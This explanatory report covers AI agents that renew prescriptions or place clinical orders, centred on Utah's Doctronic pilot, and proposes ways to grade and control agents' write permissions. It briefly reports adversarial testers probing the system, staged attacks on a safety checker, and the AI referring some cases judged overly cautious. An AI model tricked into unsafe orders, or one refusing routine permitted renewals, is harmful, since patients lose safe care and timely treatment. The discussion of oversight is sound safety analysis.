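This arrangement is unusual because the AI can write prescriptions without necessarily being able to read the patient's full chart. Lisinopril, a blood pressure drug on the list, can raise potassium, especially in patients with poor kidney function. A patient could truthfully say they had a blood test last month without knowing that it showed dangerously high potassium.

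The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether to require access to existing records, and compares the benefits of access with the information clinicians normally have when they renew prescriptions. A later, undated presentation, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, lists "improved EHR and continuity of care requirements" among the changes to the pilot but gives no details.

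The original agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Utah has since made it harder to leave phase 1. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs must now reach 250 filled prescriptions before it can advance, and the office must approve the move. The change is sensible because 250 successful renewals of cholesterol drugs would reveal little about renewing blood thinners.

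The original agreement lists what Doctronic must measure but not the scores it must reach. In a later pilot, Legion Health's system renews some psychiatric prescriptions and must agree with clinicians on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and 99% of the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. The system cannot renew antipsychotics and must refer patients to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, pregnancy or signs of mania, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

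### Results from the first five months

Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. It referred the other 28% to a physician, who considered the referral appropriate in 69% of cases and overly cautious in the rest. At those rates, 1,000 requests would lead to the following:

| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal, first physician agrees | 655 |
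| AI recommends renewal, first physician wants more information | 65 |
| AI refers the case, physician agrees | 193 |
| AI refers the case, physician finds this overly cautious | 87 |

A second physician reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So in about 22 of every 1,000 requests, the software recommended a renewal that neither physician accepted on the information available.

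The 97% figure makes the AI look better than the 91% figure does, because only disagreements got a second review. If second physicians had also checked the renewals that the first had accepted, they might have objected to some. They overruled the first physician in about two-thirds of the disputed cases, which suggests that many renewals are a matter of judgement but doesn't show that the AI was right in those cases.

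The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information its AI had collected. If the chatbot failed to ask a patient on apixaban about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, the reviewer might not notice the gap. In the study of AI checkers by Fox and colleagues, omissions were much harder to catch than false statements.

Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report percentages but not the number of cases, though Fierce describes the sample as small. If there were 250 requests, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals, including about 5 that neither physician would have accepted. With so few cases, the true rate of such renewals could be from about 1% to 6%.

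A physician approved every renewal in the pilot before it went to the pharmacy. The pilot has therefore tested an AI that prepares prescriptions for sign-off, which hospitals already allow, but has not yet tested one that prescribes without approval. In phase 3, a monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals would include only one or two of the 22 doubtful ones, and those patients might already have taken the drugs.

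The state's early safety report is mildly encouraging. After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

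### Where the pilots stand

The Doctronic pilot was still in phase 1 in August, and the state had started an independent review. In late November, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy still listed October 2026 as the end of Doctronic's term. Its page had no review results and did not mention an extension, so the pilot's status in December is unclear.

Utah has nevertheless expanded the programme. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October, Legion, Nolla Health and August AI also had pilots, and the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had agreed to take part. The state's presentation to its medical board mentions about 40 further proposals.

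Nolla's pilot goes beyond renewals, because its AI can diagnose mild acne and choose a new treatment. It can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, and it must exclude children and patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding. At first, two independent doctors must approve each prescription. Nolla can apply for lighter review only after hundreds of cases with at least 95% agreement and no missed mandatory exclusions. A severe injury would pause the AI's independent prescribing and bring back review of every case.

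The office's general rule is to be less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. By that rule, acne creams are good candidates for testing, but blood thinners are poor ones because a patient can bleed to death before anyone reviews a monthly sample.

### Doctors' objections and the state's reply

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They objected that the state had told them about the pilot only after it was live. They also argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every prescription renewal, because otherwise patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

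Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the board, told Perrone that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He said he often finds that patients' conditions have changed after six months.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was checking every renewal. They promised to show the system was safe in each phase before moving to the next. The office has since set up a working group with the board.

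The state's reply is convincing about phase 1, when a doctor approves each prescription, but less so about phase 3, which most worries the pilot's critics. The American College of Physicians (2026) objected in June that agreement with physicians cannot by itself show that the AI is safe to work alone, and that reviewers may trust its recommendations too much. The College wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence on missed problems, medication errors and effects on different groups of patients before doctors stop approving renewals.

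The American Medical Association has taken a similar position. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said that without physician input AI "poses serious risks to patients and physicians alike", according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen also rejects the idea that prescription renewals are low-risk administrative work.

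Critics also think the state approved the pilot on too little evidence. Doctronic's main study before launch compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent care cases, and the treatment plans matched in 99.2% of them. State officials told Medical Economics (2026) that this analysis helped inform their decision. But treating a cough in urgent care is very different from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug for another 90 days. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania argued that Utah should have required data on renewals first.

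Doctronic's best argument is that renewal by clinicians is also flawed. Clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, and patients can run out of drugs while waiting for an appointment. A chatbot that asks every patient about side effects could be more careful than a doctor who approves 30 requests at the end of the day.

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that doctors use expiring prescriptions as a reason to bring patients in for preventive care. Automatic renewals could remove that reason, and the pilot reduces this problem by limiting the number of renewals before a patient must see a clinician. The published agreement rates don't show whether patients end up better or worse off, because they don't measure how many patients avoid a gap in treatment or how many stay on a drug they should have stopped.

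### Who is responsible if an agent's order harms someone?

The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for any problems it causes, so the patient's lawyers can make a fairly ordinary case against the doctor even if an agent drafted it. A hospital may also be liable for its staff's negligence, and a software company for a defective product.

It is much less clear who would be liable if no doctor had looked at the order. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said that courts have not settled the question, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet", according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026).

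Utah's agreement leaves patients' legal remedies in place, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers its AI. Doctronic's original terms of service disclaimed liability for the system, but the state now bars companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

Every renewal also carries a licensed physician's name, even if the physician has only approved the protocol that the AI follows. In the signed agreement, the state's licensing division promises not to enforce certain rules on unprofessional conduct against physicians who act only as the named prescriber, rely on the AI and have no direct contact with the patient. This is hard to reconcile with the state's FAQ, which describes the licensing standards for these physicians as "untouched". A patient could still sue such a physician, but the physician would have less reason to fear losing their licence.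 Requiring a physician's name on the prescription is a weak safeguard if the physician neither sees the order nor risks discipline for it.

A new EU product liability directive covers software in products sold from 9 December 2026. An injured patient will have to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. If the product is an AI agent, proving the defect and its link to the injury may depend on whether the hospital kept a record of what the agent read and proposed.

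### Should an agent need a licence?

Bressman wants a licensing system for medical AI, with common standards for deciding when it is ready to practise. Utah is considering something similar. Its presentation lists four options: a licence that would follow an FDA evaluation and a "digital residency" monitored by the state, supervision by a physician, evidence from structured trials, and monitoring throughout a model's life.

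In September 2026, Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior FDA official, argued against treating agents like clinicians. He set out six principles for overseeing agents that order tests or change prescriptions. Nonalgorithmic quotes his description of an agent as "a technology product sold for profit" and adds that an agent can affect more people in a day than any licensed clinician. Sharfstein wants independent checks on companies' claims and a role for clinicians in defining which patients an agent serves and how it works with those patients' doctors.

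He also argues that the same software can be safe in one setting and risky in another. A physician who recommends an agent that adjusts blood pressure drugs knows the patient and can step in. When a company offers the same agent to anyone online, there may be nobody who can notice that it is a bad choice for a particular person.

Sharfstein's approach fits AI better than licensing does. Licensing depends on the person who passed the test being the one who treats patients next year, but a vendor can replace an agent's underlying model overnight. Mello warned of a related problem, "scope creep", in which vendors make major changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool first received. A licence could still be useful if it applied to one version of an agent, for one task, and lapsed when either changed.

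### Automation that doctors already accept

Hospitals and clinics already let some treatment and testing go ahead without a doctor approving each case.

| Automation | What a clinician approves | What happens without further approval | What limits the harm from an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refill protocol | The criteria for renewing a drug | Staff or software renew it for patients who meet them | Recent visits and test results in the chart |
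| Reflex laboratory test | The first test, and the rule for a second | The laboratory runs the second test | No treatment starts |
| Automated insulin pump | The pump and its settings for one patient | The pump adjusts the insulin dose | A sensor shows the effect, and the patient can take over |

Refill protocols are the closest match to the Utah pilot. A typical protocol for lisinopril might let a nurse or pharmacist renew the drug if the patient has seen a doctor within a year and has had normal potassium and kidney results. Research on these protocols has mostly measured staff time and delays, so it is weak evidence about injuries. But a protocol that checks the laboratory results has an advantage over a chatbot that asks the patient about them.

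In a **reflex test**, an abnormal result automatically triggers another test, usually on the same sample. For example, a laboratory may follow a positive hepatitis C antibody test with a test for the virus itself. This saves the patient a second visit, and the main harm from an unnecessary test is wasted money and perhaps some worry. A doctor still decides what to do about the result. Letting an agent order tests under equally fixed rules would be fairly easy to justify, provided that someone followed up the results.

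**Automated insulin delivery** is more surprising, because too much insulin can kill. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and software raises or lowers the pump's insulin delivery. In most systems, the patient still enters information about meals into the pump.

Randomised trials support automated insulin dosing. Sue Brown and colleagues reported a six-month trial of 168 people with type 1 diabetes in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. With the automated system, the share of time that participants' glucose was in the target range rose from 61% to 71%. It stayed at 59% in the comparison group, who used a sensor and a pump without the automation. No one in either group had severe low blood sugar, but one person in the automated group developed a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood after a pump failure.

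A 2018 trial by Lia Bally and colleagues is even more relevant to hospitals because it tested automated insulin delivery in 136 adults with type 2 diabetes on general wards. Patients with automated delivery spent 66% of the time in the target blood sugar range, compared with 42% for those on ordinary insulin treatment. Again, neither group had severe low blood sugar.

These trials measured patient outcomes, whereas Utah's results so far show how often doctors agreed with a recommendation. Unlike most agents, each pump also controls one drug for one patient, within settings a clinician has chosen. If the pump gives slightly too much, the sensor detects falling glucose and the software can cut the next dose. An agent that orders 30 mEq of potassium gets no such feedback until the next blood test, which may be hours later. It can therefore be reasonable to automate a dangerous drug with fast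 feedback, while a milder drug with slow feedback may still need a doctor's approval.

Even a well-tested insulin pump can fail because of the software used with it. In 2024, the FDA announced a recall of a phone app for one manufacturer's pumps after the app kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pumps' batteries. The company had received 224 reports of injuries. The trials measured how well the system controlled glucose and could not have detected a fault in a later version of the app.

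ADVOCATE, a programme of the US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), funds AI agents that would help manage heart disease. The plan includes agents that could adjust patients' drugs, a second AI system to supervise those agents, and an application for FDA authorisation.

Treating heart disease is much harder for software than delivering insulin or renewing prescriptions. Patients with heart failure often take several drugs that raise or lower potassium, and many also have kidney disease. The supervising AI could help, but only if it doesn't miss the same errors as the first agent, as the AI reviewers in Ghafouri's study often did. A trial could randomly assign patients to such an agent or to usual care and compare deaths, hospital admissions and dangerous potassium levels.

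## How should write permission be divided among actions?

Hospitals have no agreed standard for which actions an AI agent may take alone. Most published proposals grade agents by one or two features, such as how badly an error could hurt a patient or how closely a person supervises the agent, and so leave out other differences between actions. For example, a wrong potassium infusion can kill within minutes, while a wrongly deleted allergy record can kill months later, and staff are much less likely to notice the deletion in time.

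### What the published proposals grade by

The guidance from the Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI grades AI tools by how close they are to decisions about patient care and by what could go wrong if they perform poorly. Hospitals should check tools that inform or drive clinical decisions more often than administrative and documentation tools, which they can check periodically. The guidance has no separate levels for reading and writing. It also puts documentation tools in the group checked less often, although one such tool produced the false diabetes diagnosis in the English patient's record.

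The Joint Commission now also offers a certification programme. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, it assesses how an organisation governs AI and does not certify particular products or uses. A certified hospital would still have to decide whether an agent may, for example, order potassium.

The coalition, known as CHAI, released a guide to agents in July. CHAI (2026) recommends that an authenticated person approve an agent's output before it enters the record, and that the record mark what the agent added or changed. To choose safety measures, hospitals should ask clinicians how they would supervise a staff member doing the same task. They should also ask what an agent could get wrong that a person almost certainly wouldn't. For example, a nurse who can't find a kidney result would probably stop and ask, but an agent might carry on without it.

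CHAI's *Agentic AI — Unified T&E Framework* organizes testing in a grid of six types of action and ten areas of risk, including irreversible actions, severity of harm and whether someone can override the agent. The types of action are mostly technical, such as calling a tool or operating a screen, so an order for a vitamin and an order for intravenous potassium can fall under the same type.

Some academic frameworks grade agents by how much of the work people still do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) has three levels, from assistants whose every suggestion needs confirmation to agents that run whole workflows with minimal oversight. In *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*,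 the AI cannot commit any changes at the lower levels. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades agents by the accountability an organisation will accept, and expects most to stay in the first three of its five levels. These scales describe the possible arrangements well, but they don't determine which one suits a particular action, such as ordering a blood test or an infusion.

Frameworks that grade by potential harm come closer to a suitable way of dividing write permission. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* uses four tiers based on how severe and direct the harm could be, from administrative errors (R0) to errors that can cause immediate injury (R3). *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* also grades by clinical risk and would let agents monitor laboratory values and spot missing tests automatically.

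*Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure* adds the patient's condition as a factor in judging an action's risk. Booking a follow-up visit is usually low-risk, but the risk is higher if the patient has recently had low blood pressure or worsening kidney results. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* proposes limiting agents according to how serious and reversible an action is. It recommends human approval before irreversible steps, instead of a nominal review at the end.

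*Why Hospitals Need Authority Maps for AI Agents* (Tsipursky, 2026) proposes an authority map for each agent, a record that names its accountable owner, the data it may access, the actions it may take without approval and those that need authorisation. The map gives the hospital one place to record each action's grade, though it doesn't assign the grades. Many hospitals may lack even this basic record. CHAI reports that one health system found about three times as many agents built with approved low-code tools as uses that had passed formal review.

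### Four criteria for each action

**Severity** is the worst harm that a plausible error could cause. The average harm would be misleading, because most wrong statin renewals do little damage but a few cause serious muscle injury. Severity is the main reason to require a clinician's approval before the agent acts.

**Time** is how long staff have before an action's effect becomes irreversible. They have all night to cancel an order for tomorrow's blood test, but only a few minutes to stop an infusion that starts immediately. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* treats the delay between an action and its discovery as the key safety variable for agents that act alone. That delay needs to be compared with the time staff have, because discovering the order after six hours is early enough for the blood test but too late for the infusion.

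**The chance that someone notices** depends on who sees the action next and whether it looks wrong to them. A patient with an appointment on the wrong day will probably call, but nobody at the bedside sees that an allergy is missing from the record. A hospital can estimate this chance by planting errors in a test system and counting how many of them staff find before the deadline.

**Reach** is the number of patients one fault can affect before someone stops it. The published frameworks pay this less attention, though an interviewee in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* warned that unreviewed entries would severely affect lives "with a large enough N". A rough estimate needs only two numbers:

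patients affected = faulty actions per hour × hours until someone stops the agent

If an agent renews 60 prescriptions an hour, gets 1 in 10 wrong and runs for 20 hours before anyone notices, the errors affect 120 patients.

Adding the four into a single score would be a mistake, because a good result on one cannot always offset a bad result on another. For example, if a wrong infusion runs tonight, it does not help that a pharmacist is certain to notice it tomorrow.

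### Ten actions, graded

The placements below are based on reasoning, as no trial has compared them, and a hospital could reasonably disagree with several. They also assume that the law allows the action.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Time to correct it | Would someone notice? | Reach | Suggested permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a visit note | False or missing facts mislead later care | Until a clinician signs | Often for false facts, less often for omissions | High | Draft |
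| Route a message to a staff queue | An urgent message waits | Hours | Yes, if unread messages trigger an alarm | High | Write without sign-off |
| Book a routine visit | Care comes too late | Days or weeks | Yes for a wrong date, rarely for missed urgency | High | Write without sign-off if the patient is stable |
| Order a routine blood test | An unnecessary needle, or a result nobody follows up | Until staff draw the blood | Sometimes | High | Write without sign-off, under fixed criteria |
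| Renew a statin | Usually minor, occasionally serious | Days or weeks | Rarely, since the tablets look familiar | High | Draft at first; later, write under a signed protocol |
| Send medical advice to a patient | The patient acts on it | Minutes | Rarely | High | Draft |
| Release a test result | Distress, or a breach of another patient's privacy | None | Only afterwards | High | Fixed rule, with a clinician deciding exceptions |
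| Delete an allergy | A fatal reaction | Until the patient next gets the drug | Very rarely | Medium | Write with sign-off |
| Stop an anticoagulant | A stroke or another clot | Hours or days | Rarely, since no dose arrives | Medium | Draft |
| Order intravenous potassium | A fatal heart rhythm | Minutes | Often, by a pharmacist or nurse | Low | Draft, with a firm dose limit |

Deleting an allergy should get almost the same protection as ordering potassium, even though it looks like routine cleanup, because a pharmacist or nurse may never see the deletion. Adding an allergy is safer if the record labels it as unconfirmed, but a false entry can still lead clinicians to withhold treatment.

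The same action can also belong in different rows for different patients. Under the heart failure framework, software would reassess the risk each time, using the patient's condition, any missing information and the consequence of a wrong recommendation. A hospital could start with a simpler rule, such as not letting an agent reschedule appointments for patients discharged within the past 30 days.

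Several of the low-risk actions may not need an agent. CHAI cautions that fixed, validated routines are better for many workflows and that unnecessary autonomy adds cost. For example, ordinary software can follow the rule "Repeat the potassium test the morning after a replacement dose" without a language model.

### What the controls cost

Limiting an agent to drafts takes up clinicians' time and makes patients wait, and if nobody opens a draft, the patient gets nothing. The benefit of this limit depends on clinicians reading the drafts carefully, so *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* advises hospitals to set an expected review time and track how often clinicians reject proposals. A rejection rate near zero may mean that clinicians are approving proposals without properly reviewing them. Hospitals should also set an alarm for drafts that stay unsigned too long.

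With delayed release, an action takes effect after a set wait unless someone cancels it. An hour's wait is harmless for a letter but could kill a patient who needs an emergency drug. A delay might have stopped MaineHealth's condolence letters, but only if someone had checked the queue before they went out. Delayed release can't replace a signature on orders, because Medicare doesn't let hospitals treat a doctor's silence as approval.

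Dose and drug limits are easy to run and do not depend on anyone's attention. A firm maximum blocks a 300 mEq dose of potassium however convincing the agent's reasons are. It does not stop an ordinary dose from going to the wrong patient, and some patients need more than the limit, so staff need a quick override that the agent cannot use. Pharmacists also have to keep the limits up to date.

A rate limit caps how many patients a faulty agent can affect. If an agent may renew only 10 prescriptions an hour and staff take 20 hours to notice a fault, it can affect at most 200 patients, even if every renewal is wrong. But the limit also delays renewals on busy days. If 400 patients requested renewals at once after a long weekend, the last of them would wait 40 hours unless staff stepped in.

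An independent rule-based check examines each action before the record system carries it out. Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, describe a detailed version, and Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, is one of the co-authors. Their software runs five checks in order:

1. Does the agent have permission for this action and this patient's data?
2. Does every claim point to a source in the record?
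3. Do the hospital's policies allow the action, and has the agent met the prerequisites?
4. Is the request complete and consistent?
5. How risky is the action, who is responsible for it, and who must sign?

The software then approves the action, returns it for revision, blocks it or refers it to a person. High-risk orders remain drafts until a clinician signs them. When the software has to interpret free text, it cannot approve an action if its confidence is low. Wu and colleagues suggest a starting confidence cutoff of 0.9, with higher cutoffs for irreversible or urgent actions such as medication updates. People write the rules, and the agent cannot learn or change them during use.

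This check evaluates an action against a snapshot of the chart taken before the agent proposed it. That makes the decision easy to investigate later, but the snapshot can go out of date. If a normal potassium result arrives between the snapshot and the order's release, the software could approve a dose the patient no longer needs. A hospital should therefore repeat the check at release.

Someone also has to write a rule for each danger, and overly strict rules delay good orders. Wu and colleagues mention an earlier safety system that intercepted all 162 staged attacks, but its developers tested no harmless cases, so nobody knows how often it would block legitimate work. *ClinGuard* has run only on past hospital records, and Wu and colleagues do not yet claim that it benefits patients. Ghafouri's simpler rules missed many planted errors unless AI reviewers were used with them.

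Reviewing a sample of actions after the fact takes the least staff time but prevents the least harm. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* accepts it only if staff can readily reverse the actions, there are too many to review one by one, and a reliable system flags unusual ones. Random samples easily miss rare errors. If 5 of 1,000 renewals are seriously wrong, a 5% sample has about a 23% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample has about a 41% chance.

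**A shut-off** suspends the agent. The hospital must decide what triggers an automatic pause, who can pause and restart the agent, how staff will do its work in the meantime, and how often to test the shut-off and the backup plan. Backup staff are the main expense, particularly at night and on weekends. A pause can leave tasks unfinished, so the shut-off should send a list of them to a named person.

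Together, these controls may cost more than some hospitals can afford. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) predicts that complying with even the general guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI will require substantial new investment in monitoring, incident reporting and documentation. A small hospital may do better to permit only a few actions and supervise them properly.

### How many clean cases are enough?

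Suppose an agent makes a serious error in a fraction *p* of its orders. If the errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* orders is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Cases without a serious error | 95% upper limit | Serious errors this allows in 100,000 cases |
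|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

The first two rows match the original limits of Utah's first two phases. Even 250 clean cases cannot rule out an error rate that would seriously harm many people once the agent treats 100,000, although the true rate could be far below the limit, or even zero.

The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they recognise only 60%, the limit rises to 3 ÷ (250 × 0.6), or 2%. Reviewers can also miss errors if nobody follows up with patients. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the company to report harm from renewals when it "becomes aware" of it. If a patient goes to another hospital with internal bleeding and never tells Doctronic, the renewal could therefore count as free of serious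 error.

One serious error does not have to end a trial, but it raises the upper limit on the serious error rate to about 4.7 ÷ *n*. After 250 cases, the limit would be 1.9% instead of 1.2%, and the hospital would need about 145 more cases without a serious error to return to 1.2%. The hospital should also find out what caused the error, because it may come from a fault that affects every patient of a certain kind, such as those with kidney failure, rather than occurring at random.

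Clean cases are evidence only about the version of the agent that handled them, and only for similar patients and tasks. If a hospital places 20 intravenous potassium orders a week, collecting 3,000 cases would take almost three years, and the vendor would probably replace the model several times before then. Hospitals could pool their results if they used the same version with similar settings, but even then nobody is likely to collect 300,000 supervised potassium infusions. For rare and dangerous actions, a clean record will rarely be enough to establish safety, so hospitals have to rely on dose limits and a clinician's approval.

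CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* separates three kinds of human intervention: reviews that policy requires, cases where an agent rightly asks for help, and cases where staff have to rescue a task the agent should have managed. Only the last kind counts as the agent's failure. Without this distinction, an agent that asked about a missing kidney result would look worse than one that guessed. CHAI gives no threshold for how much autonomy is safe, so each hospital must set its own for each action.

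Write permission can then expand in small steps. Stanford University IT's *Responsible Agentic AI*, a general guide for staff, recommends giving agents read-only access unless writing is necessary, testing them in trial runs that change nothing, and starting with small batches. Wu and colleagues propose that agents earn autonomy separately for each type of task, so booking 3,000 appointments correctly would not qualify an agent to prescribe. Agents would also lose autonomy automatically if their results worsened.

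### Should agents ever place orders alone?

Doctors' organisations have mostly opposed autonomous AI. In June 2026, the AMA adopted a policy that AI should assist and not make decisions on its own. In its August framework, the AMA also insists that doctors remain central to care, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). The AMA represents doctors, whose work is at stake, but its case doesn't rest on self-interest alone.

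One reason for caution is that an agent can't see the patient, and the Utah Medical Board (2026) wants a clinician's reassessment at every refill. Another is that no hospital can show by counting cases without errors that an agent's worst errors are rare enough. Permission may also be hard to withdraw. If a hospital reassigns the staff who used to do the work, it may keep a faulty agent running because nobody is left to take over.

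Supporters of earned autonomy reply that today's arrangement also harms patients. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that doctors spend about 14 hours a week on paperwork for insurance approvals and refills, which delays their response to laboratory results and serious side effects. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, blames patients' failure to take prescribed drugs for over $100 billion a year in avoidable medical costs, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. That figure is weak evidence for automatic renewal, since many patients stop taking a drug because of its price or side effects, or forget to take it.

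Routine sign-off has also been criticized. HLTH (2026) imagines a doctor who clears a queue of an agent's proposals in under four minutes and approves an anticoagulant dose based on an outdated weight. The article argues that such approval is more dangerous than either full autonomy or full human control because it only looks like oversight. The scenario is invented, and the conclusion goes too far, because the physicians in Chanda's experiment kept most of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. But the complaint about responsibility is fair. Participants in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* expected to remain responsible for work they had handed to an agent, and to take on new work monitoring it.

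Hospital leaders who favour more autonomy for AI agents rarely want it all at once. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) calls autonomy "a dial, not a switch". Lee Schwamm of Yale New Haven Health sees the greatest opportunity in agents that deliver care directly to patients, but he told Becker's, in an article reposted by Awesome Capital, that unsettled liability and unexpected harm are major barriers.

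Much of this dispute depends on facts that hospitals could measure. Sign-off is worth keeping for an action if it prevents more serious harm than it causes:

agent's serious errors × share that clinicians catch > serious harm from waiting and wrong refusals

If an agent makes 100 serious errors in 100,000 orders of one kind and doctors catch 60% of them, sign-off prevents 60 errors (all numbers here are invented). If waiting for a signature seriously harms 10 patients, sign-off is clearly worthwhile. A better agent might make only 10 serious errors in the same number of orders, and doctors who have grown used to good orders might catch 30% of them. Sign-off would then prevent 3 errors, while the delay would still seriously harm 10 patients.

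Hospitals have little data on any of these numbers for agents' orders. They could plant errors to see which ones clinicians catch, and use audit trails to see how long drafts wait and what happens to patients meanwhile. They would also need to compare the agent's error rate with doctors' on the same task. The most convincing evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to an agent alone or to the same agent with sign-off, and compared injuries and missed treatment. Statin renewals or routine blood tests would be reasonable places to start, because mistakes there are usually mild and slow to take effect.

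Even if the agent did better in a trial, people would still disagree about accountability. Some patients would accept a slightly higher risk to have a doctor who knows them make the decision and answer for it, while others would rather get their tablets the same day.
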